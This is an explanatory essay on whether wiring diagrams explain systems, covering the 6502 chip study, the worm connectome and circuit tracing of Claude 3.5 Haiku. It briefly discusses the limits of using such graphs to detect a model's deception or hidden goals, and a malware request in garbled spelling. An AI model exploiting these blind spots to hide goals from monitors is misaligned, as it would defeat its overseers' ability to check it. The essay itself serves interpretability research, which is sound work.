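Next they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one of the published counts must be slightly off.)

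The 186 transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might draw that conclusion, much as neuroscientists speak of face areas.

An adder shows how a general-purpose part can seem to belong to a single game. When a one-bit adder receives 1 and 1, it outputs 0 and passes a carry to the next column. Suppose a transistor in the lowest column sets the carry wire to 0, by connecting it to ground, whenever there is nothing to carry. The experimenters disabled transistors by locking them on, so disabling this one would hold the wire at 0 all the time, and the lowest column could never carry. Suppose also that each game does one addition while it starts (the sums here are invented).

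| Game | Sum at start-up | In binary | Correct result | Result with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | 5 + 3 | 101 + 011 | 8 | 6 |
| Space Invaders | 4 + 3 | 100 + 011 | 7 | 7 |
| Pitfall | 6 + 1 | 110 + 001 | 7 | 7 |

Only Donkey Kong adds two odd numbers, so only it needs the missing carry. If it uses the result to find its next instruction, the processor fetches from the wrong place and the game crashes. The experimenter correctly records that the fault stops Donkey Kong and neither of the other games. But Space Invaders or an untested fourth game would also fail if it ever added 3 and 3. The transistor's job is to set the carry in the lowest column, which nobody would work out from a list of games that crash.

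The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect are equally easy to misinterpret. Some may belong to instructions that the games do not use before the first frame. Others may already have been on whenever their state mattered.

Jonas and Kording's methods section shows that they forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on. They nevertheless write of removing transistors, and retellings often describe the transistors as removed or silenced. A transistor stuck on is more like a neuron that never stops firing than a dead one, and a transistor stuck off could well crash a different set of games.

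They also considered larger lesions. Destroying the whole graphics chip would show roughly where the graphics come from, but they did not accept that locating a function, at any scale, amounts to understanding it.

### Recording the chip

The remaining methods start from recordings of activity. Jonas and Kording treated each off-to-on switch of a transistor as a spike to make the chip's data resemble a brain's.

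Physiologists often look for a neuron's tuning, meaning how its firing rate varies with some property of the world. Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's recent spikes with the brightness of the pixel that the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some fired most at one brightness and others responded in more complicated ways, much like cells in the visual system. But none of the five that they singled out has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. A transistor that is active during one stage will seem tuned to whatever brightness is common on the screen at that time.

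Jonas and Kording then looked for coordination among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, which suggested that the transistors were close to independent. If 64 independent transistors each switched in 5% of time windows, about three would switch in a typical window and twenty would almost never switch together. But when they shuffled the data to see what independence would produce, the number of transistors switching together was very different from the number in the real recording. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation in neurons, and they often expect to learn from it how neurons interact. Transistors interact in very simple ways but produce similar statistics, so the pattern is little help in identifying the kind of interaction that produced it.

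Electrodes and brain scanners often measure the combined activity of many cells. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching within five regions of the chip. Like brain signals, the averages had rhythms that differed from region to region, and their power fell with frequency along roughly the curve that some neuroscientists take as a sign that the brain has organised itself to the edge of instability. Nobody would draw that conclusion about a 6502. The rhythms are by-products of the program being run, and knowing their frequencies doesn't help to explain the computation. Jonas and Kording said they had expected the chip's activity to be concentrated at a few sharp frequencies.

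They applied a test called Granger causality to the same five regional signals to try to infer which parts of the chip influence which others. To test whether X influences Y, a researcher predicts Y from its own past, then again from the past of both X and Y. If the second prediction is better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y.

Some of the inferred influences were correct. The decoder does affect the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and the registers do affect the accumulator, the register that holds results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong the test also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it found no influence of the accumulator on the other registers, although there clearly is one. Nobody could have told the correct inferences from the wrong ones using only the five signals.

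The test can go wrong because X can help predict Y without causing it. Suppose an unrecorded part of the chip sends a signal that reaches X after one step and Y after two. The past of X will then help predict Y even if no wire leads from X to Y. Jonas and Kording used a version of the test that accounts for influences from the other recorded regions, but it cannot account for unrecorded parts of the chip.

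Finally, they analysed the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns over time. They chose six patterns because that number gave the easiest results to interpret, then compared each pattern with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

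This analysis found things that matter to a processor. A biologist who found a brain signal this closely tied to a behaviour would probably publish it as evidence that the brain represents that behaviour. But knowing that the chip has a clock doesn't explain what the chip does on each tick. Recognising the patterns also depended on the list of 25 labelled signals, and nobody has a list like that for a brain. The researchers chose particularly clear matches to show from the 150 possible pairings of six patterns with 25 signals.

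### What the study did not claim

In January 2017, The Economist reported the study as a failure of neuroscience's methods. According to the blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), the magazine's cover called the field's toolkit "faulty". That is a fair description of the methods that analyse recordings, but two of the study's points about the wiring diagram are often overlooked.

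The netlist worked extremely well for simulation. Jonas and Kording did everything in a simulator that the Visual6502 team had built from it, and which was accurate enough to run commercial games. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a computing society, mistakenly reported that the researchers pried open a chip and attached connections to monitor it. The article also concluded that people are far from duplicating the brain in electronics, but Jonas and Kording had a working duplicate of the chip throughout. They were like the clerk with the pocket calculator's netlist, except that they already knew how the chip worked and could see what the clerk was missing.

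Jonas and Kording considered connectomics valuable, because the chip's connectome had been the first crucial step towards a reliable simulation and their own study would have been impossible without it. But they doubted that anyone could work out the computation from the connectome, since the available algorithms for interpreting anatomy did little more than sort cells into types. They thought this would remain a problem even if biologists measured how every neuron responds to its inputs, information that the worm's map lacks.

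### Was it a fair test?

One objection to the lesion experiments is that starting a video game uses much of the processor at once. Lesions taught biologists a lot about the worm's touch reflex, which is a single response to a single stimulus. The course site Neuro4ML suggests recording and disabling transistors only while a player tries to move left, to trace how the chip turns a joystick signal into movement on the screen. Jonas and Kording agreed that their lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation at every step, but replied that neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement, they argued, and nobody can make an animal's brain do only one computation.

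This answers the charge that Jonas and Kording treated the chip less fairly than neuroscientists treat brains. But it leaves open whether lesions are a poor method or just need better-chosen tasks. An experimenter could settle this on the 6502 by running custom programs of a few instructions each. Jonas and Kording mentioned this possibility but did not pursue it, because biologists can't load a program into an animal.

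Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University also objected, telling Communications of the ACM that one small group's failure to work out a chip does not mean that a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools and theories, will fail to work out the brain. He compared neuroscience to astronomy when astronomers had catalogues of planetary motion but no concept of gravity. He agreed with the study's main point that data are necessary but not sufficient.

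Jonas and Kording described their own use of the methods as naive. They ran classic techniques that graduate students learn, without a hypothesis about how the chip might work, and acknowledged that newer techniques might reveal more. They also accepted that the right hypothesis would be fairly easy to test, but they worried about finding it. Guessing and testing should eventually succeed if the brain is simple enough for someone to guess its design, but otherwise there are so many possible models that the process might never arrive at the right one.

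Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that the microprocessor study left out stimulation, which neuroscientists increasingly use. Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly all the neurons in the brains of young zebrafish as the fish swam against a simulated current, destroyed selected cells with a laser, and then stimulated small groups of neurons to see which others responded. Benster argues that a similar approach could work on a chip from the bottom up. A researcher would vary the voltages on one transistor until its rule was clear, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then with a circuit as large as an adder. The researcher could then use the netlist, which shows how these modules connect, to work out the whole hierarchy.

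The proposal is plausible for a chip, but it depends on knowing which transistors to isolate. Three transistors will reveal a gate's rule if they all belong to that gate, but very little if they come from different gates. Benster sees a similar difficulty with the brain, since nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like a processor's.

One objection is that brains differ from processors. A small team designed the 6502 to carry out one instruction at a time, whereas brains evolved and do many things in parallel. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and a brain can sometimes reassign the work of a damaged area. Jonas and Kording advised scepticism about generalising from one to the other, but argued that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of switching transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types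 of neuron. It also has fewer modules and behaves identically every time, and experimenters can alter any part of it. Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect the same methods to produce more meaningful results on brains.

That reply is weaker for some methods than for others. Random noise and extra cell types would not make Granger causality more reliable. The case of tuning is less clear, because tuning is more informative if neighbouring cells do related jobs. Jonas and Kording conceded that brain areas may be more modular than regions of the chip, though they suspected this is partly an illusion. Lesions may also disrupt brains less. When Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed neurons in zebrafish, the fish usually kept swimming, but differently, which is more informative than a blank screen.

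The study has another weakness that none of these critics raises. Jonas and Kording already knew the right answer and judged for themselves how far each result fell short of it. They did not score the results or give them to neuroscientists unfamiliar with processor design. Their negative verdict is convincing for tuning and rhythms, where the natural interpretation is plainly wrong. It is harder to say what an uninformed team might have worked out from the correct clues, such as the clocked transistors and the read-write signal.

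### Three remedies, and a scored repeat

Jonas and Kording suggested three ways to do better. Experimenters could isolate one computation, for instance by controlling exactly which code the chip runs during a lesion. Theorists could suggest what to look for, since anyone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Statisticians could develop methods that look explicitly for hierarchy or combine data from several processors. Jonas and Kording proposed testing such ideas on the chip, because a good method for understanding brains should also help with a processor. They thought neuroscientists would not understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking", but did not think it was impossible for them to do so.

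Wang and Kording (2022) came closest to repeating the original study in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They used the same simulator and the same three games, but examined only which transistors affect which others. The netlist lists connections without their causal direction, so they altered each transistor in turn and counted it as a cause of any other transistor whose activity changed within the next half-tick of the clock. To avoid duplicates, they kept only transistors whose activity was unique during the stretch of recording they were analyzing.

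The results depended heavily on timing. One transistor had no effect on any other at the moment of the test, despite its connections. Another, indirectly linked to the clock, affected a large share of the chip at one moment but only a few transistors, or almost none, at two earlier ones. A neuron that has no effect when stimulated may therefore have an important connection that was idle at the time. This complicates the comparison between the worm's synapses and its signal propagation, since even a deterministic system has connections that matter at some moments and not at others.

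*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the resulting data among the benchmarks for methods that infer causes from observations. Wang and Kording used the data to score several methods, including two that the 2017 study had relied on. They gave the methods only recordings of the undisturbed chip and had them rank pairs of transistors by how likely one was to affect the other. The score is higher when true causes are nearer the top of the list, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Random guessing scores about the same as the proportion of pairs that are causal, which was less than 0.01 in the first stretch of recording (about 300 of 36,000).

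| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Neural network trained on known causes | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The two standard methods did much better than chance, but most of the pairs they ranked highly were false positives. The trained network did far better. Wang and Kording trained it on pairs of transistors from one half of the chip, labeled with the results of their interventions, and tested it on the other half. They used only Donkey Kong for training, but the network did about as well on the other games.

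The network needed many correct answers from the same chip. Nobody has a comparable collection for a brain, although experiments that stimulate neurons one by one are beginning to provide some. Even with a perfect score, the network would have listed only which transistors affect which, without showing how they form registers and adders.

### Engineers who know what to look for

Engineers do recover registers and adders from netlists, and have published methods for doing so for two decades. They want to find faults, stolen designs and malicious additions in chips whose plans they don't have. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on this work. An engineer starts from what the field calls a "sea of gates", much as Jonas and Kording started from transistors, but also uses extensive knowledge of how people design chips.

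To find an adder, for example, the engineer can look for a row of nearly identical groups of gates, each passing a signal to the next, as an adder passes a carry. The engineer must then work out which end of the row takes the lowest digits. The lowest input digits can change every digit of the result, as when adding 1 to 011 gives 100, but the highest can change only the top digit and the final carry. Once the inputs are in order, a program can prove that the circuit gives the same output as an adder for every possible input. Similarly, storage elements that share a control signal probably belong to one register, and those whose next value depends on their present value may hold the current step of a procedure.

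This puts the remedy of better theory into practice, and it gets much further than the neuroscientific methods did. In one project that Karadağ and colleagues describe, researchers went from a netlist, which lists a circuit's components and connections, to a Python program that replicates the circuit's behaviour. So a complete wiring diagram can lead to an account of what the parts compute. But the engineers' methods depend on chip designers building nearly everything from a small stock of familiar modules. Many of these methods compare an unknown circuit with a library of known ones, and nobody has such a library for brains.

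Engineers have also made progress with experiments as clean as the ones Jonas and Kording wished for. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes how researchers decoded the secret internal instructions that some processors use to carry out ordinary ones. They reasoned that each internal instruction must specify an operation and the registers involved, then tested each guess by running instructions they had chosen. The internal instructions come in groups of three, so the researchers at first made all three identical to keep unknown neighbours from affecting the result. They eventually understood the code well enough to change how the processor behaves. *ProcReverser* (2026) has since automated a similar process with language models that design experiments and write test programs for processors whose internal details are unavailable. Some properties can remain undetermined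 because the measurements are too weak or fit more than one explanation.

The work on netlists is less settled than one might expect from the 187 papers. Only 30 of the tools, data sets and other materials behind them are public, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of just seven. No system yet goes from netlist to explanation automatically, because the methods for separate steps often need hand-tuned settings or rely on incompatible assumptions. The last step, interpreting the recovered algorithm in terms of what the chip is used for, has received the least attention, and researchers have so far proposed only that human experts do it by hand.

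## What does a circuit graph of a language model include and leave out?

Engineers can find an adder in a netlist because the netlist is a complete record and they know how people usually build adders. An AI model's file is also a complete record, but researchers know much less about what to look for in it.

| | The worm's connectome | The chip's netlist | An AI model's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are connection strengths known? | Only roughly, from the number and size of synapses; researchers infer many of the signs | Yes, as far as a simulation needs them, since transistors act as switches | Yes, exactly |
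| Can all activity be recorded? | Not yet; researchers record many neurons at once, using calcium as an indirect sign | Yes, in the simulator | Yes |
| Can any part be altered? | Researchers can kill or stimulate chosen neurons, but cannot set each property at will | Yes, in the simulator | Yes, to any value |
| Are there hidden channels? | Yes, extrasynaptic signalling | None in the simulator | None |
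| Was it designed? | No, it evolved | Yes, down to the transistor | People designed the architecture, and training set the weights |
| Do single units have one meaning? | Some neurons have a clear job, and others change roles with the worm's state | Each transistor follows one rule, but may serve every program | Often not; one unit can respond to several unrelated things |

In everything to do with data, the AI model is like the chip and unlike the worm. Basic facts are unsettled even for the worm's best-studied neurons. *Deciphering neural circuits for Caenorhabditis elegans behavior by computations and perturbations* (2019), a review, discusses what type of signal passes between the command neurons, the interneurons that control crawling. This question doesn't arise for an AI model, because a researcher with the model's file can stop the calculation at any step, read every activation, replace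 one with a different number and run the rest.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply Marr's three levels and find that people seem to know the answer at each one. The hardware consists of logic gates, the software carries out a defined series of matrix multiplications, and developers choose the training objective. Yet nobody can predict many of a model's abilities from its objective, training data and architecture. Part of the explanation may be that the matrix multiplications are not the algorithm Marr had in mind. They describe every model with the same architecture, whatever it has learned, much as the switching rule describes every chip built from the same transistors. People want to know the algorithm that training put into the weights. Missing parameters could reasonably explain the difficulty with the worm, but not with language models, because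 researchers have those parameters.

The AI model differs from the chip in its origins. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a major disanalogy between nervous systems, which evolved, and artificial networks, which engineers designed. Engineers did design the architecture, but they didn't choose the weights, which determine which circuits exist. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) repeats a comparison by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah between studying a network and reverse-engineering a compiled program, one already translated into machine instructions. A trained network, however, has no earlier version to recover that somebody wrote in a readable language, knowing what each part was for.

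Its units are also harder to interpret, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute to the network having fewer neurons than concepts to represent. A graph of the raw neurons would be exact but very hard to read. The graphs people study therefore replace the neurons with other parts, and this replacement can again lose information.

### Redrawing the model for one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the best-known method for making such graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote both papers and published them together in March 2025.

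One example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The output doesn't show whether the model memorised the answer from a similar sentence or took two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. A series of layers updates these numbers, and most layers have two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each token separately. Each part adds its results to the token's numbers, which later layers can use.

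To make a graph, the researchers first replace the MLPs' neurons with features. These are the units of a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which they train to produce the same outputs as the MLPs. The training penalises both errors and having many units active at once, so the transcoder learns to use only a small number of features for each token. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active at a token on average. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading passages of text in which it is active. If those passages are mostly about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

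Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of all the later ones, which makes graphs shorter. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these repetitions into features in the first layer. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the shorter graph can't show. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents how the model gets to Denmark.

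Next, the researchers run the original model on the prompt, record how much information attention moves from each token to each later one, and treat those amounts as constants. They do the same with a rescaling step. One feature's contribution to another is then proportional to the first feature's activity.

The features don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so the researchers calculate what is missing at each layer and token and add it back as an error node. The redrawn model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes guarantee it.

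Researchers can then trace how much each feature contributes to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and connects with a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the Austin feature's input. A feature that promotes naming a capital has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2, and an error node contributes −0.2. The Austin feature's total input is 3, and it becomes active if this is above its threshold. The attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow.

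Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It estimates how much each node influences the output, ignoring whether the influence is positive or negative. The Austin feature's inputs have sizes of 2, 1.2 and 0.2, and the Texas feature supplies the 2, which is 59% of the total. If the Austin feature supplies half the input to the final answer, the Texas feature has an influence of about 29% by this route. The program adds up each node's influence over all routes and by default keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows. The result can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

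People do the last step, grouping the features, by hand. One of the Texas features responds mainly to text about the state's laws and government, but that distinction doesn't matter for this prompt, so the researchers put it in a single box with the other Texas features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could handle all their cases.

In the finished diagram, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and these combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps on this prompt but also uses a shortcut at the same time.

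### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the redrawn model, so the researchers had to check their conclusion on the original, Haiku, by changing the activity of groups of features. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

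They then made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is much better evidence than the lesions gave for the chip. Many changes would stop a model from saying "Austin", just as many would crash Donkey Kong, and most of them reveal little about how the system works. Very few changes are likely to make the model name California's capital in response to a prompt about Dallas. The researchers predicted that answer from the graph, and they had chosen their groups of features before measuring the effects.

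The tests are less strict than they look in other ways. Setting a group of features to zero often changes the output too little, which the researchers suspect is because their features capture only part of each mechanism, so they usually set the group to a negative value instead. They also usually try the change over several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Because they hold attention fixed in these experiments too, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph. The informative results are the indirect effects further along, especially on the model's answer.

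### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their method in several ways, some of them on a small 18-layer research model. The estimate for whole prompts comes from Lindsey and colleagues.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How often the features, without error nodes, lead to the same next token as the original 18-layer model | 50% of test prompts | The test used only tokens that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easy ones |
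| Average error in reproducing the MLPs' output | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku | Whether the missing part matters for a given prompt |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of disabling it | 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts (1 is a perfect match) | Whether the sizes of the effects are right, since this compares only their order |
| Share of prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight | About a quarter | How other people would judge the same graphs, since this is the researchers' own rough estimate |

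In one graph, features rather than error nodes supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest began at error nodes. The second figure is lower because error nodes can contribute at every step along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each of three steps, for example, the traceable share is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

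Pruning makes the gaps larger, because it discards nodes that contributed. For a prompt about an invented acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the remaining features account for all the input to the important nodes. The default settings gave a graph with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58. A graph small enough for a reader to take in therefore leaves out much of the computation.

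The redrawn model also responds differently from the original when researchers disturb it. The two responses are fairly similar one layer after the disturbance but differ more with each further layer. The redrawn model matches the direction of the original's response better than its size. The worm simulation by Randi and colleagues also predicted the sizes of responses poorly.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their published examples are successes, and that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The absence of a mechanism from a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. In about half the rhyming poems they studied, they found that Haiku activates features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", before it starts writing the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

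The same uncertainty would affect anyone who used the graphs to check a model for deception or hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues think their method could catch some problems but would very likely miss important ones. Finding nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion that the model was dangerous.

### Causes that the graph does not show

Because the researchers hold attention fixed, the graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Suppose a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. In simpler models, researchers have found that attention goes to "Sally" because the word before it matches the latest word, "Aunt". Holding attention fixed leaves this interesting step out of the graph.

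In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph attributed the choice to a feature active just after the letter B. Ameisen and colleagues needed a separate investigation to find features that seem to mark the correct option, and they still had to guess at parts of the mechanism. They call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where attention performs the important computation.

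Error nodes also hide causes. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malicious software in garbled spelling, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

These gaps resemble the worm's extrasynaptic signalling. When researchers stimulated the neuron RID, three types of neuron responded strongly although the wiring predicted no effect. The refusal features also became active for a reason the graph doesn't show. In both cases, someone who trusted the diagram could easily attribute the whole effect to the connections it shows.

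Researchers can find out more about what a circuit graph omits than about what a connectome omits. The people who mapped the worm's synapses could not see the peptides, and nothing in the connectome marks what is missing. The researchers who studied Haiku have every attention value and know the exact size of every error node, so they can tell roughly when a graph is unreliable. They left this information out because they had no readable way to draw it.

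Adding an explanation of attention to the graph won't be easy. Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention through pairs of features, one at the token that receives information and one at the token that supplies it. If 235 features are active at each token, a single pair of tokens could have as many as 55,225 feature pairs, and the number of token pairs also grows quickly with the length of the prompt. More data wouldn't help with this, so on attention the researchers are in a position closer to that of the people who studied the microprocessor.

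The graph also leaves out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but are suppressed by features for familiar people. To explain why the model is willing to answer a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know about these suppressed features. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The worm's connectome doesn't have this problem because it includes every neuron, active or not.

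The closest equivalent of a connectome would be a single graph of how features connect on every prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues also call a "connectome". They can calculate it for part of the redrawn model, but found most of its connections hard to understand. Millions of features read from and add to the same running lists, so nearly all of them are connected, including some that are never active together. Connections between those features don't affect what the model does, even when they are strong.

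One remedy is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This makes the results easier to interpret but misses inhibition. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so the method treats the connection between them as unimportant. Restricting the graph to a narrow subject worked better. For two-digit addition, the researchers found understandable connections that apply across many sums, such as those from a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to features for totals ending in 5.

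A graph's nodes are also less certain than a connectome's. The hermaphrodite worm has a fixed 302 neurons, but researchers choose how many features a transcoder has, and features tend to become more specific as that number grows. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although many features seemed at first to mean "say 'during'".

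Feature labels can also be wrong. Looking only at text examples, the researchers thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for totals ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every two-digit addition. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to catch.

### Public tools and outside evidence

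Other researchers can now make these graphs themselves. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a public software library for finding circuits of features, which people can also use through the website Neuronpedia. According to its PyPI page, the library takes a model with already trained transcoders, calculates the direct effects among features, error nodes, input tokens and outputs, and lets users change features to test the graph.

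Using transcoders that are already trained saves a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. They estimate that training one with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,844 hours.

The library makes replication possible, but it isn't an independent replication, since Ameisen and Lindsey helped create it. When Anthropic announced the tools, it also invited others to study graphs it had not yet analysed, which could be more informative than the published successes. If several groups independently labelled and simplified the same graph, they would learn how much the final diagram depends on who draws it.

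Other research gives some support to the results on addition. The graph for 36 + 59 has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the total, and the model combines them to reach 95. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues found similar partial rules by studying raw neurons, and that Kantamneni and Tegmark found a broadly compatible method by starting from how models represent numbers. Different methods are unlikely to share all the same faults, so their agreement is reassuring. But addition is an unusually orderly task, so we can infer little from this agreement about how reliable the graphs are for something like a refusal.

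Progress on the wider problem is less clear. In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann listed circuit tracing as one way to explain a model's behaviour and reported that researchers had found circuits for multi-step reasoning. But they judged that such methods were still far from their goal of explaining all the behaviours and abilities of language models.

### The worm and the chip as precedents

Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to that of neuroscientists making a wiring diagram of the brain. They also compare their tools to the microscope, which let biologists see cells, and expect descriptive work to lead to better concepts, as it has in biology. But they warn against taking the comparison between features and cells too literally, because features, unlike cells, are not well defined. Their main finding about Haiku was its complexity, and they write that its mechanisms can apparently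 be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses neuroscience as a model for experiments. It argues that, although brains and artificial networks differ, researchers in both fields can intervene on particular components to explain particular abilities that they could not explain by observing inputs and outputs alone. In the research roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) recommend using neuroscience methods to study the internals of AI systems and then bringing AI interpretability methods back to neuroscience.

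The microprocessor study is a better warning about recording a model during ordinary use than about studying it with carefully chosen prompts. Its methods did poorly on a system much simpler than Haiku, but the chip was running whole video games. Interpretability researchers can come much closer to isolating one operation. For example, the Dallas and Oakland prompts differ by one word, and comparing them isolates the features for a state fairly well.

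In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026), an independent researcher, cites both the worm and the chip as evidence against current interpretability. Seol argues that a wiring diagram shows which parts can influence each other but not what they compute. The 6502 has 3,510 transistors and the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the problem should be far worse for AI. Seol thinks Jonas and Kording lacked a theory, formed in advance, of which structures do which jobs, and that interpretability researchers still lack one. For brains, Seol finds such a theory in cytoarchitecture, the study of how cells are arranged differently across areas of the cortex.

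Of the two cases, only the chip is evidence that a complete record may not be enough to explain a system. Researchers also failed to explain the worm from its map, but the map lacked connection signs, peptides and much else, so a complete record might have been enough.

Seol also describes interpretability as "draping correlation maps" over models, and includes activation patching in that description. But activation patching is an intervention, since researchers replace some of a model's activations and observe what changes. The complaint would be fairer if it were about how people interpret interventions, because Jonas and Kording's lesions were interventions too, and their findings about the Donkey Kong transistors were still misleading.

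The claim about theory has better support, since engineers rely on this kind of knowledge when they read a netlist. Seol's remedy is to build AI from modules specified before training, each with a different structure suited to a task such as vision or working memory. The designers would then know what each module is for, but not how it works inside, because training would set its weights.

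## Do interpretability methods recover the right answer when it is known?

Jonas and Kording wanted researchers to test their methods on systems that people already understand. AI researchers can build such systems by writing a program and encoding it in a network's weights. They can then check whether a method finds the program. In these tests, the better methods come close to identifying the large components that run the program. Methods for finding features, the units that make up attribution graphs, have often done much worse.

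### Neuroscience's methods under other names

Several of the methods in the chip study have a close equivalent in AI research.

| Method in neuroscience | Equivalent for AI models | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion: destroy a part and see what changes | Ablation: replace a component's activations with zeros, averages or values from another input | Other components may make up for the loss, or misbehave because their inputs have become abnormal |
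| Tuning curve: relate a neuron's firing to a property of the world | Top-activating examples: read the texts on which a unit is most active. Probe: train a simple classifier to read a property from the activations | The model may not use the information |
| Factorisation: approximate the activity of many neurons with a few shared patterns | Sparse autoencoder: train a second network to rebuild the activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time | The directions may rebuild the activity well without being the ones the model uses |

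Sparse autoencoders closely resemble the transcoders used to build the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they reconstruct their input activations rather than an MLP's output.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide interpretability methods into those that only observe a model and those that intervene on it. Both kinds gave misleading results on the chip. Researchers found transistors tuned to brightness through observation and "Donkey Kong transistors" through lesions.

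AI researchers have added a more demanding intervention, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) call an interchange intervention in *InterpBench*. Researchers run a model on one input, the base, but replace some of its activations with those from another input, the source. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one component holds the sum of the first two. On the base 1, 2, 3, the network answers 6. On the source 4, 5, 1, the component should hold 9. If the researcher copies the component's activations from the source run into the base run, the answer should change to 9 + 3, or 12.

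Unlike an ablation, a swap tests a stated hypothesis about what a component holds, as replacing Texas with California did for Haiku. Jonas and Kording could presumably have tried a similar swap in their simulator, such as copying a register's contents from one run into another, but they didn't.

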